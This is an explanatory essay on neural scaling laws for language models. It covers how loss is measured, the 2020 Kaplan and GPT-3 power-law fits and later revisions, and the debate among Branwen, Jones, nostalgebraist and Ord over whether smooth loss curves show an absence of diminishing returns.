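# Smooth power-law loss curves as an argument against diminishing returns to scale

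## How loss is measured and what the 2020 curves showed

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. The best-known ones are for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a January paper from the AI company OpenAI, reported that the error of these models fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against training computation, with both axes logarithmic. Later that year, OpenAI's much larger model GPT-3 extended the line to about 100 times as much computation. Several writers on AI inferred that scaling had not hit diminishing returns and that larger models would keep improving, and some came to expect powerful AI sooner. How far the curves support these conclusions depends on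 what the vertical axis measures and on the conditions under which the points fall on a line.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on text that a separate program, the tokenizer, has split into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokenizer used in the 2020 experiments had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and produced about 1.4 tokens per English word. The model predicts the next token by computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. The algorithm repeats this step over billions of tokens.

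The penalty for a single prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. The penalty is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 to three correct tokens in a row, the penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and their average is 1.46. This average is called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, and is measured in nats. A lower loss is better. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the correct tokens, not on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones.

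Many papers give perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. For the three tokens above it is 4.3, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens. Perplexity carries the same information as the loss, which is also called log-perplexity. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) note in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that researchers use perplexity both as a training objective and as an easily computed measure of a model's quality. For scale, a model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the text is partly unpredictable.

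Researchers measure the loss on text that they kept out of training, since a large enough model can lower its loss on the training text by memorizing it. The loss depends on the choice of text and on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions. Losses can be compared safely within one experimental set-up, but comparisons across set-ups need care, because a loss of 2.5 nats per token on one collection of text does not indicate the same performance as 2.5 nats per token on another collection with a different tokenizer.

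### Parameters, data, compute and the straight line

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Data, D, is the number of tokens in the training text. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

Training compute can be estimated from the model's size and the number of tokens it processes. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more, so training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token. The standard schedule of Kaplan and colleagues had 250,000 updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 131 billion tokens (several passes over the same text). On that schedule, a model with 1.5 billion parameters would need about 1.2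 × 10^21 operations. The usual unit in the 2020 literature is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine performing 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The example run would take about 14 petaflop/s-days.

A power law relates loss to compute by the formula L = A·C^−α, where A and the exponent α are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

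log L = log A − α·log C.

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α when log L is plotted against log C. Equal distances along a logarithmic axis stand for equal ratios, so the straight line means that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^−α. With α = 0.05, the factor is 0.89. A model family that starts at 4 nats would reach 3.57 after one tenfold increase, 3.18 after the next and 2.83 after a third. The exponent sets the slope, and A only moves the line up or down.

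"Law" is a strong word for what the method establishes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes scaling laws as empirical regularities within a family of comparable runs, with the same kind of architecture, data mixture, tokenizer and evaluation. Nobody derived the 2020 formulas from first principles. Kaplan and colleagues chose power laws because these fit the measurements clearly better than the alternatives they tried, such as a logarithm.

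### The experiments of January 2020

An earlier paper from the Chinese company Baidu, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), found power laws between error and the amount of training data in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponents for language models were small, about 0.07 for those predicting words and 0.09 for those predicting characters, and better architectures reduced error without increasing the exponent.

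Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with Transformers, the neural-network design used by GPT-3 and most later language models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, which are tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. The training text was WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's upvote score. It came to about 23 billion tokens, and the team trained on portions as small as 22 million. They set aside 660 million tokens for testing and measured the average loss on them over 1,024-token contexts.

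Each of the three curves came from a different procedure. For the curve against parameters, the team trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For the curve against data, they trained one model shape, with 36 layers and roughly 700 million parameters, on subsets of different sizes and stopped each run when the test loss no longer improved. For the curve against compute, they took the lowest loss that any model size had reached at each level of compute. The resulting fits are below, with N and D as plain counts and C in petaflop/s-days.

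| Quantity | Fitted law | Loss after a tenfold increase | Range | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 0.84 of its former value | six orders of magnitude | ample data, training to near convergence |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 0.80 | a little over two | a large model, stopped before it overfits |
| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 0.89 | eight | ample data, the best model size for each budget, small batches |

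Under the compute law, loss falls from 2.66 nats at one petaflop/s-day to 2.37 at ten, and perplexity falls from about 14 to 11. The 0.29-nat drop in loss is far larger than the variation of about 0.02 that the team estimated between runs with different random starting values. The large constants in the formulas depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer, so they have no deeper meaning.

The conditions in the last column matter as much as the exponents. Each law holds only while the other factors are not the bottleneck. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a single equation for parameters and data together:

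L = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103.

When data is plentiful, the second term vanishes and the loss follows the power law in N, but when data is scarce, the second term dominates and a bigger model hardly helps. According to the equation, growing a model from 100 million parameters to a billion lowers the loss by about 0.44 nats with unlimited data, but by only about 0.05 with 200 million tokens of text. The fits implied that a team making its model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid this penalty. The straight line against compute therefore describes a series of runs in which the experimenters chose a new model size for every budget and never ran short of text, rather than the effect of adding hardware to a fixed recipe.

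The compute law also includes a correction for batch size, the number of tokens the algorithm processes before each update. Kaplan and colleagues had trained nearly all their models with the same batch size. A large batch wastes compute early in training, when the loss is still high and a smaller batch would give nearly as good an update. They therefore estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches, and plotted the loss against that estimate. By their formula, the correction divides the compute by about 3 at a loss of 4 nats but only by about 1.2 at 2.5 nats. This moves the weaker models further left on the plot and makes the line slightly flatter, reducing the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. The corrected version, which they recommended for predictions, plots measured losses against partly calculated compute.

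The curves were very smooth over most of the range. The compute plot has a visible lump at about 10^−5 petaflop/s-days, where the best model changes from one layer to two, and the team left one-layer models out of the fit. The joint equation did not fit runs on the smallest portion of the text, about 20 million tokens. At the upper end, which matters for extrapolation, the team saw no departure from the trend. They knew that it had to level off eventually, and calculated that their equations would contradict each other some orders of magnitude beyond the range they had tested.

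Two other results suggested that the trends were not specific to one set-up. For a fixed model size, the shape of the network had little effect: varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 raised the loss by only a few percent, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The loss on books, Wikipedia and general web pages, which the models had not been trained on, was somewhat higher but fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2. For Transformers trained on web text, then, scale predicted the loss far better than most design choices did. The experiments provided much less evidence about other data mixtures or training methods, since every run in the main series used the same source of text.

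### Later revisions of the fits

The numbers above come from the 2020 fits, some of which were later revised. The most consequential change was in how to divide compute between model size and data. In the 2020 fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73, so most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in a study usually called Chinchilla, put the exponent at about 0.50, which means model size and data should grow at the same rate.

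Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the discrepancy to the 2020 study's small models and its exclusion of embeddings from the parameter count. Embeddings are a negligible share of a model with billions of parameters, but they make up an estimated half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Leaving them out at that size bends the relation between model size and compute. To test this explanation, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models over the 2020 size range and counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had. The exponent for model size came out at 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73.

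Chinchilla's formula includes a constant for the loss that no model can remove, and the remaining loss falls with an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, about three times as steep as the 2020 line. But when Pearce and Song fitted a plain power law without the constant to their simulated small models, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from the uncorrected 2020 figure of 0.057. A plain power law described the results well over the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, although on this analysis the quantities they plotted are not related by an exact power law. The slope of their line depended partly on what they counted and where the range ended.

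In *Skaling* (2026), a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues trained 134 models and used 404 runs from an earlier project. They found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions are off by several percent when model size and data are badly out of balance. The formula treats the effects of the two as independent, but in the measurements, increasing either one helped more when the other increased too. They added one exponent to the formula, which restores the interaction between model size and data that the 2020 joint equation had included and Chinchilla had dropped.

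## The inference drawn in 2020

### Doubts before GPT-3

When Kaplan and colleagues published their curves in January 2020, several companies had already trained, or were about to announce, models much larger than those on the plots. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Nvidia's Megatron-LM had 8 billion, Google's T5 had 11 billion and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion. Each did better than its predecessors, but some researchers thought the gains were already shrinking.

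*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, quotes an argument by Bisk and colleagues that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". They had looked at results on LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks a model for the last word of a passage, which is hard to predict without following the whole passage. Turing-NLG was twice the size of Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5 percentage points higher.

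Gwern Branwen, an essayist who soon became an advocate of scaling, had similar doubts. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen recalls expecting GPT-3 to have closer to 100 billion parameters than its actual 175 billion. Results from Megatron-LM, T5, Turing-NLG and a few other models had suggested to Branwen that the curves were starting to bend, contrary to the scaling papers, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. This was weak evidence because different companies had trained the models on different text with different methods, so a disappointing result could come from the data or methods as easily as from the scale. The same essay criticizes another group for inferring scaling trends from scattered published results in this way.

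Others doubted that anyone could pay for continued scaling. Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, told a conference in July 2019 that more compute still brought gains but that progress would slow because nobody could keep increasing compute tenfold every year (VentureBeat, 2019). In an interview that December, he put the cost of a top experiment at perhaps seven figures and said that nine or ten figures was out of the question (quoted in Fudzilla, 2019). He also said in that interview that deep learning tends to work better when scaled up. His "wall" was a budget limit, which a smooth loss curve does not address.

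### GPT-3 and the longer line

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. Brown and colleagues had trained eight models of similar design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest is the one usually called GPT-3. About 60 percent of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web, and the rest from WebText2, books and Wikipedia. The context window, the stretch of text the model can process at once, was 2,048 tokens, twice as long as in the January experiments.

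One figure in the paper plots held-out loss against compute for these eight models and six much smaller ones, the smallest with about 100,000 parameters. As in January, the power law describes the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. The fitted line is

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048,

with C in petaflop/s-days and embeddings left out of the count. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.90, almost the same factor as in January. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and at that point the line gives 1.73 nats. With a hundredth of the compute it gives 2.16.

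Brown and colleagues wrote that after two more orders of magnitude of compute they saw "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". They did not quantify the departure, and even a small one can matter because the line is so shallow. A loss 5 percent above the line is what the power law predicts for a model with little more than a third of the compute. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the four largest models used roughly 56, 140, 270 and 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so only one training run covers the last factor of 13. Still, this was a real test of the trend, which could have bent visibly over those two orders of magnitude but did not, even with a new mix of text and a longer context.

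The paper's results also countered Bisk and colleagues on the benchmark they had used, LAMBADA. Given no worked examples, GPT-3 scored 76 percent, 8 points above the previous best, set by Turing-NLG. GPT-3 is about ten times as large, so the gain is roughly 2.4 points per doubling, compared with the 1.5 that had looked like a slowdown. The training data also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it does not look like diminishing returns.

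### Branwen's case for going further

Branwen changed position in response to the paper. GPT-3 scaling was a main topic in Branwen's newsletter for that month, *May 2020 News* (2020), and Branwen kept adding to the essay for months afterwards. Its central observation is that GPT-3 had gone well past the point where trouble was expected and "the scaling curves still are not bending". The gains had not stopped or begun to require impossible increases in compute. Branwen concluded that building models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful, and guessed from the graphs that benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, would be solved by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters.

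Branwen judged that the progress of recent years was "not even half way there in terms of absolute likelihood loss". If the line held for another factor of 1,000 in compute, the loss would drop from 1.73 to about 1.24 nats. The essay is far more confident in tone elsewhere, but Branwen explicitly limited this forecast, writing that the line might continue for another two or three orders of magnitude "before crossing over and hitting harder diminishing returns".

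Branwen argued, roughly, that a falling loss matters because a model has to learn harder and harder things to keep lowering it. Early in training, a model learns crude facts, such as which letters are common. Then it learns to spell, and then which words tend to occur together. After that, the remaining errors are in passages where the next word depends on grammar, facts, physical common sense or what a character in a story knows. These passages contribute very little to the average loss. Branwen estimated that always picking the right gender for a pronoun, rather than guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. (A bit is the unit of loss when the logarithms are to base 2, and equals about 0.69 nats.) But a model can remove these last errors only by getting the hard cases right. On this argument, a model that predicted text as well as a person does, at about 0.7 bits per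 character, would have to be able to do most of what people do in writing.

Branwen had known this argument for years without finding it convincing. It shows that a sufficiently low loss would require something like understanding, but not that any affordable model would reach that loss. The necessary text might not exist, the models might have to be absurdly large, or they might go on absorbing trivia without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-2 had barely shown this ability, and its emergence in GPT-3 gave a separate reason to expect further gains from scale.

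Branwen then asks what a further 30 percent drop in loss would bring, if halving GPT-2's loss had brought so much. The halving is a unit error, because his figure for GPT-2, 3.3, is in bits and the figure for GPT-3, 1.73, is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the drop was about a quarter, assuming the test texts were comparable. The question still stands and is arguably more pressing, since a smaller drop accompanied the same new abilities. He answers "I don't know" and adds that nobody had predicted quantitatively when GPT-3's abilities would appear.

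### Jones on what companies could afford

Two months later, Andy Jones (2020) addressed the question of money in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people regularly discuss AI risk. Jones, a machine-learning researcher, used "overhang" for a situation where people have long had the means to build transformative AI without realizing it, so the first serious attempt goes much further than anyone expects.

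Jones's estimates directly answer the kind of objection Pesenti had made. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and a similar amount on capital investment. Jones rounded the total to $100 billion a year. The companies could therefore easily afford a billion dollars for a model 100 times larger. Jones also thought that compute could become much cheaper, because the $5 million estimate implied about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, while the cheapest suitable hardware came to about $25. Jones concluded that existing budgets could support a scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times, and expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times larger, "with timelines measured in months".

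Jones listed possible obstacles to further scaling, including networking, chip supply, the amount of text in the world and a breakdown of the scaling law itself. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that their equations would start to conflict at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Jones was puzzled that nobody else seemed worried, and suspected a misunderstanding. In the comments, one reader asked whether GPT-3 was already close to the limit. Another replied that the point where the equations conflict was very uncertain, perhaps anywhere from 10^4 to 10^6 petaflop/s-days, and that GPT-3's longer context had probably raised it. That is a fair reading of a rough calculation, but it leaves open whether the scaling law would hold for the next 1,000-fold increase in compute.

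The post describes what would follow if performance kept improving. With 1,000 times the compute, a successor to GPT-3 might plausibly be better than people at a wide range of economically useful work, and investment would then grow further. "That's all assuming performance continues to improve, though," Jones added. If the larger model could not compete with humans, progress would probably fall back to the pace of ordinary hardware improvement. The post does not argue that performance will keep improving, so support for that assumption had to come from the loss curves.

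### A disappointed reader

Many people saw the same paper and were unimpressed. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had been an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, responded within days in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), calling the new model "just a bigger GPT-2". The blogger considered GPT-2 the real advance because it had shown what happens when a Transformer gets much bigger, and thought GPT-3 only showed this again at a larger scale, when everyone already knew it.

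Most of the post is about the evidence that Brown and colleagues chose to present. They focused on standard benchmarks, where GPT-3 often did no better than smaller models trained for the specific task. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, scores rose when the prompt included one example instead of none, then stayed fairly flat as more were added. For arithmetic, they gave the model 50 solved problems before each question, and nostalgebraist wondered what the fiftieth could convey about addition that the forty-ninth had not. A test in which GPT-3 correctly used newly invented words in sentences impressed nostalgebraist more, but Brown and colleagues had tried it only six times.

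A reader can accept that the loss curve stayed straight for two more orders of magnitude and still consider the resulting model only a steadier version of its predecessor. In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticisms but withdrew some, acknowledging that it was useful to know what happens across so large a jump in scale, even if the answer is "nothing especially novel", and that the post had treated the basic similarity of large and small Transformers as more settled than it was.

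Only a minority in 2020 inferred from the curves that much more powerful AI would follow. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled that disappointment had been the consensus, and complained that the same people later found the results too obvious to be interesting. This is an advocate's recollection of the other side rather than a survey, but Jones's experience is consistent with it. Jones dropped everything to work on AI safety after GPT-3 and knew of nobody else who had done so, even among people who might have been expected to.

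### The argument in four premises

The clearest statement of the enthusiasts' case comes from the same skeptic. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, a draft written in July 2021 and posted that November, attributes it to Branwen and others and breaks it into four steps:

- More compute and data will keep lowering the loss without any new ideas, so someone will do it.
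- This could well continue until only the true randomness of text is left.
- A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities.
- The loss falls fast enough, and means enough, for models to become noticeably smarter within a feasible number of scale-ups.

The blogger accepted everything except the last step. Even if a language model would become a general intelligence with enough compute, it matters a great deal whether "enough" means ten times more or 10^100 times more.

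For testing against evidence, a slightly different division works better, because the first step combines something that OpenAI had measured with something it had not. The argument then reads:

1. The loss has followed a power law in compute over the whole range tested.
2. It will go on doing so for several more orders of magnitude.
3. The floor, meaning the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, is not close.
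4. Lower loss brings more ability, soon enough to matter.

Therefore scale does not face diminishing returns, and larger models will keep getting more capable.

The data of 2020 directly supported only premise 1, and only for runs that met the conditions of the fits.

Premise 2 is a forecast. GPT-3's results support it, because extending the January trend line by two orders of magnitude would have given about the right loss. One such success is a reason to take the next extrapolation seriously, but there were no measurements beyond 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which reported the January line, predicted that the curves would eventually level off.

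The fitted formula doesn't help with premise 3, because it has no floor and falls towards zero as compute grows. A formula that is wrong about the limit can still fit very well far away from it. The straightness of the line therefore suggested that the floor was not close to 1.73 nats, but gave no way to tell whether it was at 1.5 or 0.5. nostalgebraist thought there was little evidence either way on how far the models could go. Branwen based his claim that there was plenty of room partly on extending the line and partly on guesses about human performance.

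Premise 4 had some support within the tested range. Brown and colleagues raised the worry that a lower loss might reflect only accidental details of the training text, and replied that their larger models did better across a broad range of tasks. But that is a correlation among models already built, and it does not show which abilities a further drop of 0.3 nats would bring. The loss curve does not show this either, because it does not measure ability.

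The phrase "diminishing returns" is a weak point in the conclusion itself. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". A later note on the same site, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, explains that in this context the phrase means doing worse than the known power laws predict, which is not what an economist would mean.

### Earlier dates for powerful AI

A curve of loss against compute doesn't show when a given loss will be reached. To estimate a date, a forecaster also needs a target loss and a guess about how fast compute will grow. Branwen tried this in a footnote, and much of the answer comes from outside the curve.

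Branwen extrapolated the loss curve to human performance at predicting text. Branwen found no human scores for the text used in the GPT-3 plot, so used LAMBADA instead, where GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them. OpenAI had given a human figure of 1 to 2 without a source. From this Branwen guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person, which puts the human loss at 0.86 nats. On the fitted line, reaching that loss takes 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had in the 2010s, it would reach that level in about 2027. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible and said such results are a good reason to think the doubling will stop. In a second calculation, Branwen assumed limited spending and relied on cheaper hardware and better algorithms to lower the cost. On those assumptions,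 the same model would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020 and would cost about $1 billion in 2038.

The two dates are eleven years apart, although both use the same loss curve. The target loss matters just as much. If the human loss were 1.0 nats instead of 0.86, reaching it would take about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute, less than a twentieth of Branwen's figure. Because the line is so flat, a small error in the target produces a very large error in the compute. The calculation also extends the line more than six orders of magnitude past the last data point, while Branwen was willing to assume it would hold for two or three.

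Jones gave no year for human-level AI, but did expect hugely larger models within months. Nine months later a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called the post "shrill", and said that persuading the people with the budgets had evidently been harder than it looked. The forecast was wrong about investment, and without a model of that size, nobody had tested whether the loss would have kept following the power law.

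By 2021, according to nostalgebraist, many people on LessWrong and in related communities were seriously worried that the first superhuman general AI would be a model like GPT-3. In a later comment under Jones's post, a reader reported that many engineers at companies training models with more than 10 billion parameters expected such AI within five to ten years. The reader also cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave even odds of it by 2030. These expectations also had sources other than the curves. Branwen mentions that Legg had already forecast a date of about 2028 before GPT-3, based on the growth of computing power, and the engineers had seen what their own models could do. People such as Jones, who had not expected much from language models, changed their minds considerably after GPT-3, and the straight line made it easier to believe that the next model would be as big a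 step.

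## What diminishing returns means on a power law

Kaplan and colleagues used "diminishing returns" in two senses in the same paper. In their summary, they wrote that loss falls predictably while model size and data grow together, but "enters a regime of diminishing returns" if one of them stays fixed. In their closing discussion, they wrote that because the relations are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". A team that scales everything in proportion therefore avoids diminishing returns in the first sense but not the second.

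Both statements are correct, because "diminishing returns" has different meanings. Economists mean that each further unit of an input adds less than the unit before. Many people who follow AI mean that a new model's loss is higher than the fitted power law predicted. A company deciding whether to build a larger model may mean that the improvement is no longer worth its cost.

Under a power law, marginal returns diminish, but loss stays on the trend as long as the law holds. The power law alone doesn't determine whether an improvement is worth its cost, because that also depends on the value of lower loss. Much of the dispute over the 2020 curves is between critics who point out that marginal returns diminish and enthusiasts who deny that loss is departing from the trend, and both can be right.

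### The arithmetic of a small exponent

With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4 percent, because 2^−0.05 is about 0.966. A tenfold increase cuts it by 10.9 percent. To halve the loss, compute has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million.

These figures describe large jumps. The marginal return is the effect of one small extra unit of compute, which is the derivative of the loss. Differentiating L = A·C^−α gives

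dL/dC = −αA·C^(−α−1) = −αL/C,

because A·C^−α is the loss itself. One more unit of compute therefore lowers the loss by about αL/C. After a tenfold increase in compute, C is ten times as large and L is 0.891 of its former value, so αL/C is 0.0891 of its former value. A unit of compute then buys about an eleventh of what it did. Nearly all of the decline comes from dividing by C, and the exponent adds only a little.

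| Compute multiplied by | Total fall in loss | What one more unit of compute then buys, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4% | about a half |
| 10 | 10.9% | 1/11 |
| 100 | 20.6% | 1/126 |
| 1,000 | 29.2% | about 1/1,400 |
| 1 million | 50% | about 1/2 million |

On the line from the GPT-3 paper, adding one petaflop/s-day to a run of 36 lowers the loss by about 0.003 nats. Adding it to GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days lowers the loss by about 0.00002 nats, roughly 125 times less.

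Rearranging the same derivative gives dL/L = −α·dC/C, so one percent more compute lowers the loss by about 0.05 percent at any scale. The same formula therefore gives a constant return in percentage terms and a return in nats per unit of compute that falls steeply as runs get larger.

Diminishing marginal returns were also unavoidable. Loss cannot fall below zero, so it cannot keep falling by equal amounts for equal additions of compute. If the marginal return stayed at αL/C, the loss would reach zero after C/α more compute, which is only 20 times what the run had already used. No experiment could have shown constant marginal returns over the eight orders of magnitude on the 2020 plot. The experiments did show how quickly and how regularly the returns diminished. If the loss has a floor above zero, the exact figures change, because only the part of the loss above the floor can shrink.

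### Ord's case against the curves

The philosopher Toby Ord put the critics' case most fully in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on the website of the research organization Forethought. Ord agrees that language models improved remarkably and that scale was a large part of the reason, but he objects to how much compute this took. Training GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took roughly 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 operations, an increase of about 70 times at each step. Each new model was clearly better, but Ord argues that in most of life people would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take a constant need for such increases as a sign that the approach was failing.

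Ord then turns to the 2020 plots, in which error appears to fall steadily towards very low levels. Both axes are logarithmic, which hides how much compute each step takes. They are also clipped and stretched so that the line runs from near one corner of the picture to near the opposite one. Any power law with a negative exponent would look much the same plotted this way, so the line's steepness on the page is uninformative. The axis values in the compute plot show that loss halves from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold, from 10^−7 to 10^−1 petaflop/s-days.

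Drawing the compute law with the same scale on both axes makes the effect easy to see. If a factor of ten took up two centimeters on each axis, the eight orders of magnitude of compute would span 16 centimeters, and the line would drop by 8 millimeters. It would still be straight, but few people would think it showed rapid progress.

Ord also restates the exponent in a form that is easier to compare with other problems. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of compute, more slowly than if one took the square root of the compute four times in a row. Turned around, compute has to grow as the 20th power of the desired accuracy:

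C = k·a^20,

where a is the accuracy and k is a constant. For data the power is about 11, and for parameters about 13. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow as some fixed power of its size, and intractable if they grow exponentially. By that rule, the 2020 laws are on the tractable side. But Ord points out that the powers in practical algorithms are rarely above 3, and that a problem requiring the 20th power would rarely count as tractable. The Chinchilla study makes matters worse, in his view, because its curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line, as it would if the loss had a floor.

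Ord finds that the compute required rises even more steeply in a chart from OpenAI's 2024 release of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The chart plots accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students against compute, with accuracy on an ordinary axis and compute on a logarithmic one. The results form a straight line, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by a constant factor. Ord associates this exponential growth with brute-force methods that try every possible solution.

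The arithmetic about loss is right, but the word "accuracy" makes the scaling sound worse than it has to. Halving the loss from 6 nats to 3 raises the typical probability on the correct token (the geometric mean) from 0.25 percent to 5 percent, a factor of 20. Perplexity falls by the same factor, from about 403 to 20. The million-fold increase in compute that halves the loss therefore doubles its reciprocal but raises this probability twenty-fold, and nothing in the experiments makes the reciprocal a better measure of quality. Marginal returns still diminish when measured by probability. For a model at 1.73 nats, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the probability gained from the next unit to about a ninth, while the reduction in loss from that unit falls to about an eleventh.

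Ord also writes that the shape and slope of the plots show only that some power law exists. That was the useful information for someone asking whether progress was about to stall, as Branwen had been before GPT-3, because a straight line on logarithmic axes, however shallow, is good evidence against a bend within the range it covers. Ord calls the laws "impressively smooth and long-lasting" and describes them as proof of poor but predictable scaling.

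### Branwen's definition

*Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* defines diminishing returns so that only a departure from the trend counts. Branwen had given the reasoning in November 2024, in comments on the economist Scott Sumner's Econlib blog post *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. Bloomberg had just reported that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns. Sumner thought this fitted his own doubts. He wrote that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know even twice as much economics after reading a hundred more.

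Branwen agreed but said this was not news: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Researchers had measured the rate and used it to design their models. The rumors mattered only because they suggested a problem beyond the decline that the power laws already predicted. Branwen compared this to computing in general, where each operation is worth far less than in the days of the Moon landings, but Moore's law continued and computers now matter far more.

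The same comment lists several possible explanations for a disappointing model, and only the first is a departure from the trend. The model might have predicted text less well than expected, even though training otherwise went normally. The company might have used only ten times GPT-4's compute rather than a hundred times, in which case the power law predicts a modest gain. Or the model might predict text as well as expected but do no better on tests of ability, or do better on the tests without users finding it more useful. The power law would still hold in those last two cases. News reports of "diminishing returns" rarely give enough detail to tell these cases apart.

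Branwen's definition suits researchers who need to know whether their forecasts still work, but returns can be tiny without counting as diminishing. Suppose the exponent were 0.001 instead of 0.05. Doubling the compute would cut the loss by 0.07 percent, and halving the loss would take about 10^301 times as much compute. If each new model landed exactly on that line, there would be no diminishing returns in Branwen's sense, even though the next model would not be worth building. Branwen's statement that GPT-3 had not run into diminishing returns is therefore compatible with almost any view of whether scaling is a good use of money. The case for going further also rested on what the models could do.

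In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord wrote that he was generally neutral on whether the pretraining scaling laws will continue to hold. He thinks adding more chips is becoming a less effective way to get more useful models even if the laws hold, and he expects the boost that scaling has given AI progress since 2020 to fall by about half. He expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026.

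### When compute grows exponentially

A constant percentage fall for each doubling of compute becomes a constant percentage fall each year if compute keeps doubling on schedule. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If all of the extra compute went into pretraining and the 2020 exponent still applied, the loss would be multiplied each year by

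5^−0.05 = 0.923,

a fall of 7.7 percent a year. The interval for compute growth corresponds to falls of 6.7 to 8.6 percent. For a model on the GPT-3 line at 1.73 nats, this would mean a drop of about 0.13 nats in the first year and 0.12 in the second.

At this pace, compute would grow a million-fold in 8.6 years, which would halve the loss. Compute has already grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, so a million-fold increase is more plausible over several years than as a single purchase. This is the best reply to Ord's arithmetic. Ord accepts that progress over time can be impressive even when progress per unit of resources is not, but he argues that the gains come from exponentially rising inputs, which cannot rise exponentially forever.

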